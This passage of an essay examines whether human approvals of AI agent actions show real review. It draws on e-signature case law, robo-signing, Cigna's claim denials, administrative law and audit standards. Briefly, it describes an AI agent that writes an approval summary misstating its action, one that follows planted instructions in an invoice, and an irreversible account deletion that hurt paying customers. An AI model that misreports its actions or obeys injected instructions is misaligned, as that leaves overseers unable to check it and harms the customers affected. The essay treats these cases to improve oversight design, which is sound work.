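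Someone who believes they are moving savings to a safe account can check the amount and account number, find both correct, and authenticate properly. But they are wrong about the reason for the payment, which came from a phone call or message, not from the bank's display.

### When the agent writes the summary

Bybit's attackers had to break into another company to show the signers a false description of the transaction. When an AI agent proposes an action, it often also writes the description the approver sees.

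In the process Surapani and colleagues describe, an agent's language model receives definitions of the available tools and produces a structured call with arguments, which the host software executes. If the agent also writes a sentence for the approver, that sentence is separate from the call, and nothing ensures that the two match unless developers build a check. A short description can also cover many actions. In an example from *The Agent Operating System (AOS)* (Sharma and Shah, 2026), a request to "investigate the failed deployment" may lead to file reads, network connections, the use of credentials and changes to configuration.

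An agent can write a misleading summary without being malicious. The agent in the deletion case may have concluded that accounts without logins are unused and recorded that as fact. An agent that follows planted instructions, as in the invoice example, could describe raw customer data as summary totals.

Developers can instead generate the text from the call's actual arguments, much as ERC-7730 does, or run a preview that calculates the effects without carrying them out. The invented examples below show how each might look for the deletion.

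| Type of display | What the manager might see | What produces it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's summary | "Remove 1,200 old accounts that nobody uses" | The language model | "Nobody uses" is a guess, and wrong for 40 accounts |
| Description from the arguments | "Delete every account with no login for 24 months" | A fixed template filled in from the tool call | The call contains nothing about payments or automated access |
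| Preview of effects | "1,200 accounts will be deleted, including 40 with paid subscriptions" | A trial run against the database | Includes subscriptions only if a developer thought to add them |

The description from the arguments is the most reliable guide to what the agent asked the software to do, but it can leave out almost everything the manager needs. If the agent applied the filter earlier and then passed a list to the deletion tool, the call contains 1,200 account numbers and no filter. An accurate description would then be "Delete accounts 10482, 10517, 10533" and so on for several pages. The manager would need to know the 24-month rule to spot the mistake, but the description would not mention it.

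Of the displays compared here, only the preview shows the paying customers, and it is clearly the most useful one for this deletion. But it can go out of date if the accounts change before the deletion, and it won't show consequences outside the database, such as a customer's own software failing overnight. Ledger, which makes signing devices and wrote the first version of ERC-7730, also argues that simulations remove context, so a legitimate transfer from one blockchain to another can look like a total loss. Ledger has a product to promote, but its criticism applies here too. A preview of a sensible clean-up would also show 1,200 accounts disappearing, so the manager would still need to know the agent's reason for deleting them.

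The reason for an action usually has to come from the agent, so the agent's summary is worth keeping. It would be safer to put the summary below the arguments and the preview, label it as the agent's own explanation, and generate the arguments and the preview with code that the agent cannot change.

### Keeping a copy of the prompt

Whichever display the company chooses, it needs to store the prompt as the manager saw it. Regenerating it later from the logged arguments is risky because a developer may have changed the template since. The W3C standard suggests signing either an image of the screen or the data together with the style sheets and other settings that affect its appearance. Alsaid and Mitchell describe a commercial product that converts a document to a static image, displays the image for approval and then signs it. They note that images use more bandwidth and are less flexible.

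The stored copy of an approval prompt should include the full text, the version of the software that displayed it, and a record of which parts the approver could see without scrolling or opening a collapsed section. The log can then store a hash of this copy next to the decision to link them. The company has to keep the copy as well as the hash.

The copy's reliability also depends on where the software makes it. A server can store the prompt it sent, but compromised software on the manager's laptop could display something else. A screenshot from the laptop is closer to what the manager saw, although an attacker who controls the display may be able to fake that too. A separate device that both displays and signs the request is harder to tamper with, but 1,200 accounts would be hard to show on its small screen.

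### What the stored prompt is evidence of

Suppose the company did store the manager's 180-word prompt, and the prompt doesn't mention customers who connect only through their own programs. The manager could not have learned about these customers from the prompt, but might have known about them from another source, such as the conversation with a colleague the day before. If an examiner can rule out other sources, the omission shows that the approval was not informed, no matter how carefully the manager read the prompt.

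A false statement is stronger evidence that an approver misunderstood an action than an omission is. If the prompt included the agent's false claim that nobody used the accounts, the manager had a reason to believe it. Bybit's executives were in a similar position, and their valid signatures are not evidence that they understood the transfer they authorised.

If the ninth sentence of the stored prompt states that 40 of the accounts belong to paying customers, the company can use the prompt to prove that the manager was shown that fact, but not that the manager read the sentence or saw why it mattered.

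## How courts treat electronic signatures by people who did not read or understand

Courts regularly deal with people who clicked "I agree" and later say they never read what they agreed to. In the United States, many of these disputes concern arbitration clauses, in which people agree to take their claims to a private decision-maker instead of suing in court. Typically, a worker sues a former employer, the employer produces an arbitration clause with the worker's electronic signature, and a judge decides whether the case can stay in court.

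Some workers deny that they signed. The judge then has to decide whether the worker signed or someone else used the worker's account. This question is called attribution, and audit trails often settle it. Other workers admit they signed but say they didn't read or understand the document. Audit trails matter much less to these claims, because a signature usually binds people whether or not they read what they signed.

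### The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act

Nearly every US state has adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a model law under which even a click is a signature if the person makes it with the intent to sign. Section 9 attributes a signature to someone if it was "the act of the person". A party relying on the signature can show this "in any manner", including with evidence that a security procedure, such as a password, reliably identifies the signer. According to the drafters' comments, a weak procedure still counts as evidence but carries less weight.

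In this sense, something can be a person's act without the person knowing about it. In an example from the comments, someone's computer orders goods automatically when stock reaches a set level, and the order is attributable to that person even if they never looked at it. Under section 14, two parties' programs can form a contract "even if no individual was aware of or reviewed" what the programs did.

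Section 10 covers something close to an approval prompt. Someone who types 1,000 instead of 100 while ordering from another party's automated system can cancel the order if the system gave them no chance to prevent or correct the error, and if they report the mistake promptly, return the goods and haven't benefited from them. The comments suggest a confirmation screen as one way to give buyers a chance to correct errors. If the system displays one, the buyer loses this right, even if they clicked through without reading it, and has to rely on the ordinary law of mistake.

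### Evidence of who signed

In Ruiz v. Moss Bros., a 2014 California case, a car dealer had a form with Ernesto Ruiz's name on it and a date and time beside the name. According to the law firm Ballard Spahr, the dealer's business manager described how employees log in with their own ID and password, but never explained how Ruiz's name came to be on the form. The court said, in a passage quoted by Shaw Law Group (2015), that it would have been enough for the manager to explain that only someone with Ruiz's login could have placed the signature, and that they did so at the printed time, 11:47 a.m. on 21 September 2011. The dealer seems to have lost because the manager did not give this short explanation.

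Rosa Fabian said that a finance company had arranged a solar panel loan with her by phone and put her name on the contract without her consent. The contract carried marks from DocuSign, an e-signature service, including the words "ID Verification Complete". In *Fabian v. Renovate America, Inc.* (2019), the California Court of Appeal noted that the company had not explained who sent her the contract, what the marks meant or how anyone had checked her identity. The court upheld the trial court's ruling that the company had not proved she signed.

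Four workers who sued the staffing company Aerotek for racial discrimination swore that they had completed its online hiring application but had never seen the arbitration agreement. Aerotek's program manager demonstrated and explained the software in court. Each candidate chose a password and security questions that the company did not know, and nobody could submit an application without signing every document. The software timestamped each step, and Aerotek could not alter those records. The trial judge believed the workers, but the Supreme Court of Texas reversed in *Aerotek, Inc. v. Boyd* (2021). It held that no reasonable person could doubt that the workers had signed, and that simply denying it was not enough to cast doubt on reliable procedures.

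Aerotek's records also show how quickly the workers went through the documents. One signed the arbitration agreement at 6:42 p.m. and submitted his whole application a minute later. The court used the times only to establish that the workers had signed, and it concluded that they had "signed, and therefore consented to" the agreements. It had no reason to consider whether they had read anything, because they argued only that the signatures weren't theirs.

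A more specific denial succeeded in *Barrows v. Brinker Restaurant Corporation* (2022), decided by the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit. Savannah Barrows, a former Chili's employee, swore that she had never seen the agreement, heard of the signing software or used the restaurant's computers. Her employer had a signature in her name, made from the restaurant's internet address on a day when she was at work. But anyone who knew her work state, her birth month and year, and the last four digits of her social security number could open her account, and the employer had all of this information. The judges also reasoned that a signature from the employer's own computer could suggest that a manager had made it. They sent the case back without deciding who had signed.

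An assistant manager who was a witness for the employer in that case had sworn that he never completed these forms for other employees. After the employer won in the trial court, he tried to withdraw the statement, saying that he had not read it closely and that managers did complete the forms. The appeals court did not consider his new account. If that account is true, the signing system recorded employees as signing forms that their managers had completed, and the employer defended those records with a statement that its witness had not read closely.

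Many signers say only that they can't remember signing. The Second Circuit does not ordinarily treat this as enough to require a trial, though in Ruiz the same claim was enough to make the dealer prove the signature. In Parrish v. Vulcan Materials, decided in September 2025, a worker said he could not recall reviewing or signing an arbitration agreement. Perkins Coie's *Arizona District Court Underscores the Importance of Robust E-Signature Authentication* lists the evidence that persuaded the court he had signed it. The agreement carried his social security number, date of birth and postcode, and the internet address used to sign it. He had chosen a password that the employer could not retrieve. The records also showed that the system created his next forms immediately after the agreement and someone completed them later that evening.

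Gaps in the records can also decide a case. The National Law Review's *A Fact-Intensive Inquiry* (2025) describes a California employer that lost in 2024 after the worker pointed out that her arbitration agreement had no internet address, although all her other forms did. The article objects that California courts now expect employers to rule out every other possible signer. Even a sound procedure may not show who was at the keyboard. In a case covered in Haynes Boone's *Arbitration in the Fifth* (2025), the court found the employer's procedures sufficient to attribute the signature to the employee, but still allowed further inquiry because the employee said a hiring manager had clicked through the documents.

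These cases suggest that the company needs more than the manager's name in a log to prove that the manager approved the deletion of the 1,200 accounts. If an administrator can reset the manager's password and approve requests from that account, the log doesn't rule out the administrator. An office internet address doesn't rule out anyone else in the building. The company also needs a witness who can explain how the approval system works.

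### Sanchez v. NYC Medical Practice

Andrea Sanchez sued a plastic surgery business in the Bronx, and the business asked the court to enforce an arbitration clause. The trial court refused in October 2024 and permanently blocked arbitration. On 30 September 2025, an appeals court unanimously reversed that decision and dismissed her complaint (*Sanchez v. NYC Medical Practice, P.C.*, published by FindLaw).

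The clinic submitted the agreement with Sanchez's electronic signature, a signature certificate, and an audit log of who had accessed the document, when, and from which internet address. The court held that this was enough to show an agreement unless Sanchez could rebut it. The clinic did not need a witness with personal knowledge of the events, or anyone from the signature company to vouch for the software. This standard is much easier to meet than the one in Fabian, where the company lost because nobody explained the DocuSign marks. The two states have different rules, and the signers also gave different evidence. Fabian denied signing, while Sanchez said she could not recall it.

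Sanchez also argued that the log did not show that she was at the clinic when someone signed the agreement. But the log used Coordinated Universal Time, which is four or five hours ahead of New York. Converted to New York time, the log showed her there at about the time she said she had visited, so her own account helped the clinic's case.

Her remaining argument was that she could not speak, read or understand English, and so could not have knowingly given up her right to a jury trial. The court rejected this by relying on an earlier New York decision, under which a signer in her position is expected to make "a reasonable effort to have the document explained". It did not find that she knew English or that someone had translated the agreement, so she would have lost even if everything she said about her English was true.

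The clinic did not need evidence that she understood, because the court made it her responsibility to get an explanation.

### The duty to read and its exceptions

Lawyers call this principle the duty to read. Nobody checks whether people read a contract before signing it, and if they don't, it generally binds them as though they had.

The rule exists partly because the other party relies on the signature. A landlord who hands over the keys after a tenant signs a lease can't see what the tenant understood, and would be taking a serious risk if a private misunderstanding could cancel the lease. The tenant can usually prevent the misunderstanding more easily than the landlord can, by reading the lease or asking about it.

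The rule also provides certainty. If contracts bound only people who had read them, anyone who regretted an agreement could say they hadn't read it, and the other side could rarely prove otherwise. In Aerotek, the Supreme Court of Texas raised a related concern, noting that as many as 14% of US retail sales in 2020 took place online and warning against invalidating electronic contracts unnecessarily.

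Courts continue to apply the rule strictly. Anderson, Bjork and Maatman's *California Court Of Appeal Severs Overbroad And One-Sided Terms* describes an October 2026 California decision about a worker who preferred Spanish and had signed an agreement in English. The court gave his limited English no weight because he offered no evidence that he had told the employer about it or asked for a translation. Their law firm's blog also reports that a federal court in Washington State held another worker to terms he had accepted by ticking a box, although he did not remember ticking it. He also argued that he was too unsophisticated to understand the terms, but the judge refused to presume this from his job or pay.

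One exception is fraud about what the document is. If someone tells a signer that a contract is a delivery receipt, the signer has not agreed to a contract in any ordinary sense. In Justia's summary of *Nunez v. Cycad Management LLC*, a California worker said his employer had told him that an English document he could not read was about a company change, and had ordered him to sign it or lose his job. The document was an arbitration agreement, and the court refused to enforce it, partly because the employer had misrepresented it.

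People also need adequate notice that there are terms to read. In the Chili's case, the employer argued that Barrows had accepted arbitration by continuing to work, since the agreement was in a manual on its internal website. The Second Circuit replied that making a document available to employees who look for it does not give them enough notice to accept it that way. The Washington worker, by contrast, had ticked a prominent box about the arbitration clause.

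A third exception, unconscionability, lets a court refuse to enforce a contract that is unfair both in how the parties made it and in what it requires. ADR Services' *ADR Case Update April 10 2025* (2025) reports a California case involving a different signer named Sanchez, who had limited English and was given no translation or explanation. According to Counsel Stack (2025), he had a sixth-grade education, and his lawyer estimated that arbitration would cost $25,000 to $30,000. The court found the agreement unfair in both respects. His situation resembles the New York patient's, but he won by arguing that the whole agreement was unfair, not just that he had failed to understand it.

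In February 2026, California's highest court held in Fuentes v. Empire Nissan that a document can be almost unreadable without being unconscionable. A car dealer had given a new employee less than five minutes to review a long arbitration agreement in small, blurry text, according to Axelrad (2026). JD Supra's *Tiny Fonts, Narrow Holding* describes the clause as a 900-word paragraph about three inches tall. The court found a high degree of unfairness in how the dealer obtained the signature and held that judges must therefore examine the terms closely, as GMSR's *Fuentes v. Empire Nissan, Inc.* (2026) reports. But it also held that small print cannot make a fair term unfair, because font size "does not affect the substance of an agreement's terms" (quoted in Gibson Dunn's *California Supreme Court Holds That Legibility And Prominence Of Arbitration Provisions*, 2026). The trial court still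 has to consider whether there was a valid contract. If there was, the employee could be bound by fair terms that she could hardly have read.

### Signing for oneself and approving for others

These decisions were about whether signers had to accept the consequences of their own signatures. Andrea Sanchez, for example, gave up her own right. The company in the deletion case might cite them because it has a named account, a time and a recorded approval, and parties with similar records have won in court. But the manager's approval affected other people. The 40 paying customers, whom the approval step was supposed to protect from the agent's mistakes, lost their accounts with no prompt to read and no chance to refuse.

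The reasons for the duty to read also apply little to approvals of an agent's actions. The rule exists largely to give both parties certainty about their obligations, and a signed contract does that even if nobody read it. But an approval provides almost no protection against a bad deletion if the manager didn't read the prompt. In a contract dispute, the business relies on the customer's signature. When an agent acts on customers' accounts, the customers rely on the business to check each action beforehand, and they gain nothing from a rule that treats the manager as having read the prompt.

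A log that is enough to win an e-signature case may therefore show nothing about oversight. The clinic beat Sanchez without proving that she understood, because contract law did not require that proof. In *2nd Circ. Arbitration Ruling Guides On Electronic Signatures*, the employer-side lawyers Schoonmaker and Doddy (2022) advise employers on making these agreements enforceable, but concede that a click "does not provide sound evidence that an employee read, understood and agreed". They recommend software that records when someone opens a document, and suggest that this shows the employee was at least familiar with it. That goes too far, because an employee can open a document without reading it.

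In one case, though, a court used a log as evidence of what a party knew. Fenwick's *Using E-Signatures in Court* (2020) describes a North Carolina business that denied signing contracts for merchant services. DocuSign's records showed that someone with access to the company's email had viewed the contracts, signed them and later viewed the completed copies. The court relied on this to find that the business knew about the contracts and had accepted them, regardless of who had signed. But knowing that a contract exists requires much less than understanding it. By the same standard, the manager knew about the deletion as soon as the prompt appeared, even if the manager did not understand it.

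The exceptions to the duty to read are more useful for judging approvals because they depend on how someone described the document, whether the signer could read it and how much time they had. A company can record all of these for an approval prompt. If the agent wrongly wrote in its summary that nobody used the accounts, the manager was in a similar position to the worker whose employer misdescribed the arbitration agreement. But the worker's remedy, release from the contract, works less well here because clearing the manager of blame would not restore anyone's account. Outside ordinary contracts, the law sometimes requires more of signers, for instance when they swear that they have reviewed a file or consent to take part in medical research.

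### Responsibility without proof of understanding

The company could reply that it doesn't need to prove what the manager understood. It gave the manager the authority to approve deletions and a chance to refuse this one, so the manager is responsible for the decision. This argument is reasonable, and the duty to read supports it. Holding people responsible for what they approve lets courts decide who bears a loss without investigating anyone's thoughts. It also gives managers a reason to read the prompt, because they can't avoid blame by not reading it.

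But the manager's approval may add little to the company's own responsibility towards its customers. Under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a business can be a party to contracts that its software made without human oversight. The Act does not cover deletions like this one, but if courts treated agents' other actions in the same way, the company would be responsible for the deletion with or without an approval. The approval would then matter mainly between the company and the manager. An approver can help customers by stopping the mistake, but assigning responsibility afterwards does not show that the approver had a chance to stop it.

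It is also not always fair to hold the approver responsible. If the prompt didn't mention the paying customers and the manager had 60 other requests waiting, more careful reading would not have helped, and blaming the manager would make them answer for a badly designed process they probably couldn't change.

A company that takes this position can say that a named manager accepted responsibility for the deletion. If it also tells customers that the manager reviewed the deletion, the duty to read is not evidence that the review happened.

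## When the law asks whether a review was real

A signature can bind people to a contract they never read, but by signing some documents a person also claims to have examined something. A person who signs an affidavit swears that certain facts are true, and often that they know them first-hand. An employee who swears they checked a borrower's file but never opened it has made a false statement, even if every figure in the affidavit is correct. Insurers' doctors, government officials and staff who oversee automated decisions can have a similar duty to review a case before deciding it. When someone doubts that they did, courts and regulators need evidence beyond the signature.

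### Robo-signing

In many US states, a lender must sue before it can take a borrower's home. If the borrower contests the case, the lender can ask the judge to decide it without a trial, and supports the request with an employee's affidavit about the loan. In August 2009, Jeffrey Stephan of the mortgage company GMAC signed such an affidavit for a case against Nicole Bradbury, a borrower in Maine. The following June, her lawyer questioned him under oath.

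In the *Oral Deposition of Jeffrey D. Stephan* (2010), Stephan said he signed 6,000 to 8,000 documents a month, or about 400 a day, and agreed that it might have been 10,000 the previous December. At 400 a day, someone who did nothing else for eight hours would have 72 seconds per document, and Stephan also ran a team of 14 people.

Stephan's affidavit stated that he had the loan records under his "custody and control". He testified that he entered no data in those records and didn't know how GMAC kept them accurate. His training for the job had been three days beside another team leader. He knew that judges relied on his affidavits, but he could not remember signing this one.

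It is less clear what Stephan checked. He testified that he compared each affidavit with GMAC's computer system before signing. But according to ProPublica's *Read the Depositions That Sparked the Foreclosure Scandal*, he testified that neither he nor his team verified the information, and that he did not sign in front of a notary, although the rules required it. The ABA Journal's *Ally Employee's Admission Could Pave Way to Nationwide Foreclosure Challenges* reports that he admitted never reading the paperwork. Perhaps he compared a few figures with the screen and signed without reading the rest. He kept no log of what he signed or checked. The department's notaries logged only the documents they notarised.

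Beth Ann Cottrell, an employee of the bank Chase, testified that she had no personal knowledge of the documents she signed, but had "personal knowledge that my staff has personal knowledge". She and her fellow managers signed about 18,000 documents a month. Managers have to rely on their staff, but someone who signs an affidavit based on personal knowledge is telling the judge that they know the facts themselves.

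GMAC called the problem a procedural error. In a statement published in National Mortgage Professional's *GMAC Apologizes for Actions of Robo-Signer*, the company said that it believed the affidavits were factually accurate and that its internal review had found no misstatements about the loans. Most of the affidavits may have been accurate, but judges need someone to check the records because some loans will have errors, and a signer who doesn't look will approve those too.

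GMAC's parent company, Ally, stopped evictions in 23 states. In February 2012, the five largest mortgage servicers, including Ally, agreed to a settlement of about $25 billion with the federal government and 49 states. The settlement required employees who signed affidavits to have personal knowledge based on a review of the records, and it barred the companies from paying staff by volume in ways that encouraged haste. The pay rule probably matters as much as the review rule, because a signer with 400 documents a day can't review each one properly, even after promising to.

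### Cigna's 1.2 seconds

In March 2023, ProPublica reported on how quickly doctors at Cigna, one of the largest US health insurers, were rejecting claims. Many states require a doctor to review a claim before an insurer rejects it on medical grounds. Cigna's system, PxDx (short for "procedure-to-diagnosis"), checked each test or treatment against a list of the conditions for which Cigna considered it appropriate. If the patient's condition wasn't on the list, the claim went to one of Cigna's medical directors, doctors who could reject claims in batches with an electronic signature. "It takes all of 10 seconds to do 50 at a time," one former Cigna doctor said. Over two months in 2022, Cigna's doctors rejected more than 300,000 claims this way, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

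The figures came from Cigna's own documents. Each month, the company sent its medical directors a scorecard that showed how fast they had cleared PxDx cases. One director had rejected 121,000 claims in January and February. Even if that doctor had spent all of the normal working time in those two months, about 330 hours, on these claims, each would have received less than 10 seconds. This calculation does not use the 1.2-second average, which Cigna disputes.

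Cigna told ProPublica that it created the system to speed up payment of routine claims, and that it was "incorrect" to say doctors rejected claims without examining them. In a formal answer to a lawsuit by patients, Cigna (2025) also denied that PxDx is an "algorithm". Its fullest account is in the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), which both sides filed in that case. Cigna said there that the medical directors reviewed the procedure, the diagnosis code, the coverage policy and other basic information before they agreed to a denial, and that the 1.2-second figure was inaccurate.

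The patients' insurance plans stated that a medical director would decide whether care was medically necessary. Cigna argued that it had complied because doctors used the PxDx algorithm to reject the claims. The US District Court for the Eastern District of California disagreed in its *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025). The judge held that the plans' plain language did not allow an algorithm to decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button". California law also reserves these denials for professionals competent to evaluate "the specific clinical issues involved". The judge wrote that doctors who spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each request could not even oversee the algorithm.

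This was an early ruling on whether the case could continue, so the judge had to assume that the patients' allegations were true and did not decide whether the reviews took 1.2 seconds. He dismissed the claims for unpaid benefits because the patients had not identified the plan terms that entitled them to payment. The remaining claims are about how Cigna made its decisions, and the patients can pursue them without first proving that Cigna should have paid.

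Cigna's records also helped the company. One of its medical officers swore that Cigna sends the patient a separate letter for every PxDx denial, and that it had none for three of the six patients who sued. The patients offered no evidence against this, so the judge found that Cigna had not used PxDx on those three and dismissed their claims about it. The missing letters counted as evidence because the officer had explained when Cigna would have sent them.

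Average time per claim would be a poor measure if the doctors only had to approve the matching rule, because a doctor could study one rule for an hour and then apply it to thousands of claims within seconds. But the California statute requires a competent professional to decide each request. In the deletion case, the manager spent 9 seconds on 1,200 accounts, or less than a hundredth of a second per account. That average means little if the manager's job was to review the filter, but if the company tells customers that a person reviewed each account, it proves the statement false.

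The case was still in progress in August 2026, when both sides filed the *Joint Stipulation and Proposed Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026). By then, Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages of documents, and lawyers had begun questioning its witnesses under oath. The proposed schedule gave the patients until 29 October to ask the court to let them sue on behalf of everyone affected. An earlier order had set the trial for November 2027.

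### The Morgan cases

US courts faced a similar dispute in the 1930s. The Secretary of Agriculture had cut the rates that agencies could charge for buying and selling livestock at the Kansas City stockyards. The law required a "full hearing" first. An examiner took the testimony and an acting secretary heard the arguments, but the Secretary signed the order, which stated that he had given "careful consideration" to the entire record. The agencies alleged that he had neither heard nor read any of the evidence and knew only what his staff had told him.

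The US Supreme Court held in *Morgan v. United States* (1936) that the market agencies had the right to prove that the Secretary had not considered the evidence and, if they did, to have his order set aside. "The one who decides must hear," Chief Justice Hughes wrote. The Secretary's own statement that he had considered the record was not conclusive, because otherwise officials could satisfy the law "by mere assertion". Staff could still collect, sift and analyse the evidence, as long as the Secretary considered and appraised it before deciding. By that standard, a manager could rely on a colleague's analysis of the deletion filter, but not just on the colleague's assurance that the deletion was fine.

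The dispute returned to the US Supreme Court three more times. In *Morgan v. United States* (1938), the Court voided the order because the agencies had not received a full hearing. The Secretary later set rates for the same period again, and this time the agencies' lawyers questioned him in court about how he had studied the record and whom he had consulted. The record ran to 1,340 printed pages, plus thousands of pages of exhibits.

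The Secretary's answers did him no harm, since they showed that he had handled the record much as a judge would. But in *United States v. Morgan* (1941), a majority of the US Supreme Court held that he "should never have been subjected to this examination". The majority reasoned that such questions would destroy a judge's independence, and wanted courts to respect officials in the same way. In the 1936 case, the government had warned that agencies could be paralysed if anyone who disliked a decision could make officials testify about how carefully they had considered it.

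The Morgan decisions therefore give people a right to an official who has considered the evidence, but usually prevent them from questioning the official about how they did so. Under the "presumption of regularity", courts also assume that officials have done their duty properly unless someone shows otherwise. In a ruling published by Environmental Law Reporter (1971), a federal court called this presumption "a particularly strong one".

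The Supreme Court explained the exceptions in 1971, in a dispute over a highway through a park in Memphis. If officials recorded formal findings when they made a decision, a challenger needs strong evidence of bad faith or improper behaviour before questioning them about their reasoning. If they recorded no findings, a court may require them to testify, because there may be no other way to learn their reasons. The justices did not accept the government's affidavits, which were written for the lawsuit, as a substitute for a record made at the time of the decision.

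These protections are for public officials, so a private company could not use them to stop a court from hearing the manager's account of the deletion, just as GMAC could not prevent Stephan's deposition. But the rule about findings suggests a sensible practice for companies too, which is to have managers write down their reasons when they approve an action. Those notes are better evidence than reasons reconstructed after customers complain.

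### Meaningful human involvement in Europe

European data protection law can treat a decision differently depending on whether a person really took part in it. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to decisions based "solely" on automated processing if those decisions have legal or similarly significant effects on them. It makes exceptions for decisions that a contract requires, a law authorises or the person has explicitly agreed to. The article does not apply if a person makes the decision, so companies have a reason to add an employee who clicks "approve" on whatever the software recommends.

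The EU's data protection regulators said in their 2018 guidelines on automated decisions that human oversight must be more than "a token gesture". The reviewer should have the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data. As with Article 14 of the EU AI Act, a company can document authority and competence in advance, but those documents don't show whether the reviewer considered the data in a particular case.

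In April 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal considered human involvement in decisions about drivers in two rulings. Uber had closed several drivers' accounts over alleged fraud and said employees on its risk team had investigated the cases and made the decisions. A lower court had accepted this in 2021, but the appeals court rejected it because Uber had not shown that its employees' involvement was more than symbolic. The judges therefore treated the decisions as automated and ordered Uber to explain the reasoning behind them. In the other case, they ordered the ride company Ola to explain automated decisions about its drivers, including its use of fraud scores.

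The appeals court in the Uber case, like the court in the 1936 Morgan decision, did not accept the decision-maker's word alone as proof of a review. The Dutch ruling is more demanding because the company had to supply the evidence. A driver can't easily find out what a risk team did in another country, but Uber can record which files its employees opened and why they agreed with the software.

The UK kept the GDPR when it left the EU, but replaced Article 22 through the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. The new rules allow more automated decisions, with tighter limits on those that use sensitive data such as health records. Companies have to tell people about significant automated decisions, and let them contest those decisions and ask for a person to intervene. A decision counts as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in it. Anyone applying this test has to consider,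 among other things, how far the decision relied on profiling (the use of personal data to evaluate or predict things about someone). The Act does not set a minimum review time, but ministers can make regulations about what counts as meaningful involvement.

### Evidence of an empty review

Volume was the most useful evidence against GMAC and Cigna because it limits how long any review could have taken. An investigator needs only the number of decisions and the hours available, which employers often record for other reasons. But if the manager had approved only one request all week, that would show there was plenty of time for a review without proving that one took place.

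Average times are easier to dispute, as Cigna has done. They can also hide differences between cases, since a doctor might approve 49 obvious ones at once and spend a minute on the fiftieth. An average of 1.2 seconds is too short for reading patients' files, but much longer averages are harder to interpret.

A reviewer's access to the relevant material can be clearer evidence than the length of the review. Former Cigna employees told ProPublica that the doctors saw no patient records, and a doctor can't consider a record that never appeared on the screen. Cigna said its doctors saw the codes and the coverage policy. If both accounts are true, the dispute is about whether codes and a policy were enough for a medical decision. In the deletion case, a company could check whether the manager had permission to open the account data and whether anyone opened it before the approval.

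Reviewers' disagreements with the system can show that they had real authority. Cigna said its medical directors could and would overturn denials on appeal if they received evidence that the care was necessary. That is evidence of a working appeals process, but it shows little about the first decision. Cigna had also estimated that only 5% of people would appeal a PxDx denial. Disagreements recorded before denials went out would be better evidence that doctors were making the decisions.

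Written reasons help because other people can test them. Nick van Terheyden, a doctor in Maryland, appealed after Cigna refused to pay for his $350 vitamin D test. A second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal because van Terheyden's records did not show an earlier deficiency, although he needed the test to find out whether he was deficient. An outside reviewer later found the test medically necessary, and Cigna paid. The second doctor may have spent much longer on the case than the first and still got it wrong, but the written reason made the mistake easy to see.

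Live questioning exposed the most about Stephan because the lawyer could compare each statement in the affidavit with what Stephan knew. It revealed more about his usual practice than about the Bradbury loan. He had signed the affidavit for that loan ten months earlier and did not remember it. GMAC's lawyers also told him not to answer many questions about how his team prepared the affidavit, saying this was confidential legal work. A company that wants to know what an approver understood can ask much sooner and without these restrictions.

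### When the approver takes the blame

In a 2019 paper, the researcher Madeleine Clare Elish warned that the people nearest to an automated system can take the blame for failures they had little power to prevent. Elish called this role a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In this case, the person operating the system absorbs the blame, which protects the technology and the company behind it. Elish's examples include the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant and the 2009 crash of Air France flight 447. In both, attention focused on the operators' mistakes, although the design of the systems had made those mistakes more likely.

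Stephan partly fits this description. He became the public face of robo-signing, but he worked for a company that gave him three days of training and about 400 documents a day. Still, he signed sworn statements, and someone who can't do a proper review can refuse to swear to one. He might have lost his job for refusing, so he deserves less blame, but not a complete excuse. The manager in the deletion case has a stronger excuse if the company never explained that clicking "Approve" would count as stating that a review had taken place.

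Having a named approver also does not always protect the company. Ally was part of the 2012 settlement, and the patients sued Cigna, not its doctors. But settlements and class actions are slow and rare, while an employer that wants someone to blame for a bad deletion can discipline the manager the same day.

Removing approvers' names from the records would not solve this problem. Bradbury's lawyer knew whom to question because Stephan's name was on the affidavit, and what he learned led to an investigation of the whole industry. It would be fairer to keep the names and also record the conditions of each review, such as how many requests were waiting, what data the approver could open and whether they could refuse without a penalty. If the manager had 60 other requests to clear that morning, those records would give the manager a defence and lead investigators to whoever set the workload.

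## How auditors test whether a review took place

Outsiders learned how GMAC and Cigna reviewed their cases only after the companies had acted on thousands of those reviews. Financial auditors, by contrast, test reviews every year, usually before anyone has reported a problem. Managers check figures that other employees prepared, and an auditor who wants to rely on those checks must find out whether the managers do them properly.

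In the US, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) sets the standards for auditing listed companies. Many other countries, including the UK and Australia, adapt the International Standards on Auditing (ISAs), written by the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB). These standards cover financial statements, so they don't require the company in the deletion case to do anything about its agent, but the company could borrow their methods.

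### Sufficiency and appropriateness

PCAOB's *AS 1105*, the US standard on audit evidence, defines "sufficiency" as the quantity of evidence and "appropriateness" as its quality. *ISA (UK) 500 (Updated January 2020)*, the FRC's UK version of the international standard, has nearly the same definitions. Auditors need more evidence when the risk is higher and less when the evidence is better. But PCAOB warns that more evidence of the same type cannot make up for poor quality, so a thousand log entries marked "accept" are no better than one as evidence that managers read the prompts.

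Evidence is appropriate only if it is both relevant and reliable. Relevance depends on what the auditor wants to establish, and sometimes on where the auditor starts. In the FRC's example, an auditor who suspects that some of a company's recorded debts are false can start from those records, but one who suspects that the company left some debts out has to look elsewhere, for instance at later payments and suppliers' statements. Similarly, an auditor who starts from the approval log won't find a deletion that nobody approved.

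The reliability of audit evidence depends on its source and circumstances. Auditors generally trust an independent source more than the company, an original more than a copy, and what they observe more than what they infer. They also prefer a record written at the time to a later recollection. These rules have exceptions. For example, an independent source may know little about the subject.

Hashes, signatures and outside checkpoints all make an approval log more reliable. None of them makes it more relevant to what the manager understood.

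### Inquiry, observation, inspection and reperformance

A control is a step a company takes to prevent or catch errors. Under the PCAOB's *AS 2201*, the US standard for auditing controls over financial reporting, auditors test whether a control would work if competent people with enough authority followed it. They separately test whether the people who operate it follow its design and have that competence and authority.

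The standard ranks four kinds of test by how much evidence they ordinarily produce. From least to most, they are inquiry (asking people), observation (watching them work), inspection of the relevant documents, and reperformance, in which the auditor independently carries out the control again and compares the results.

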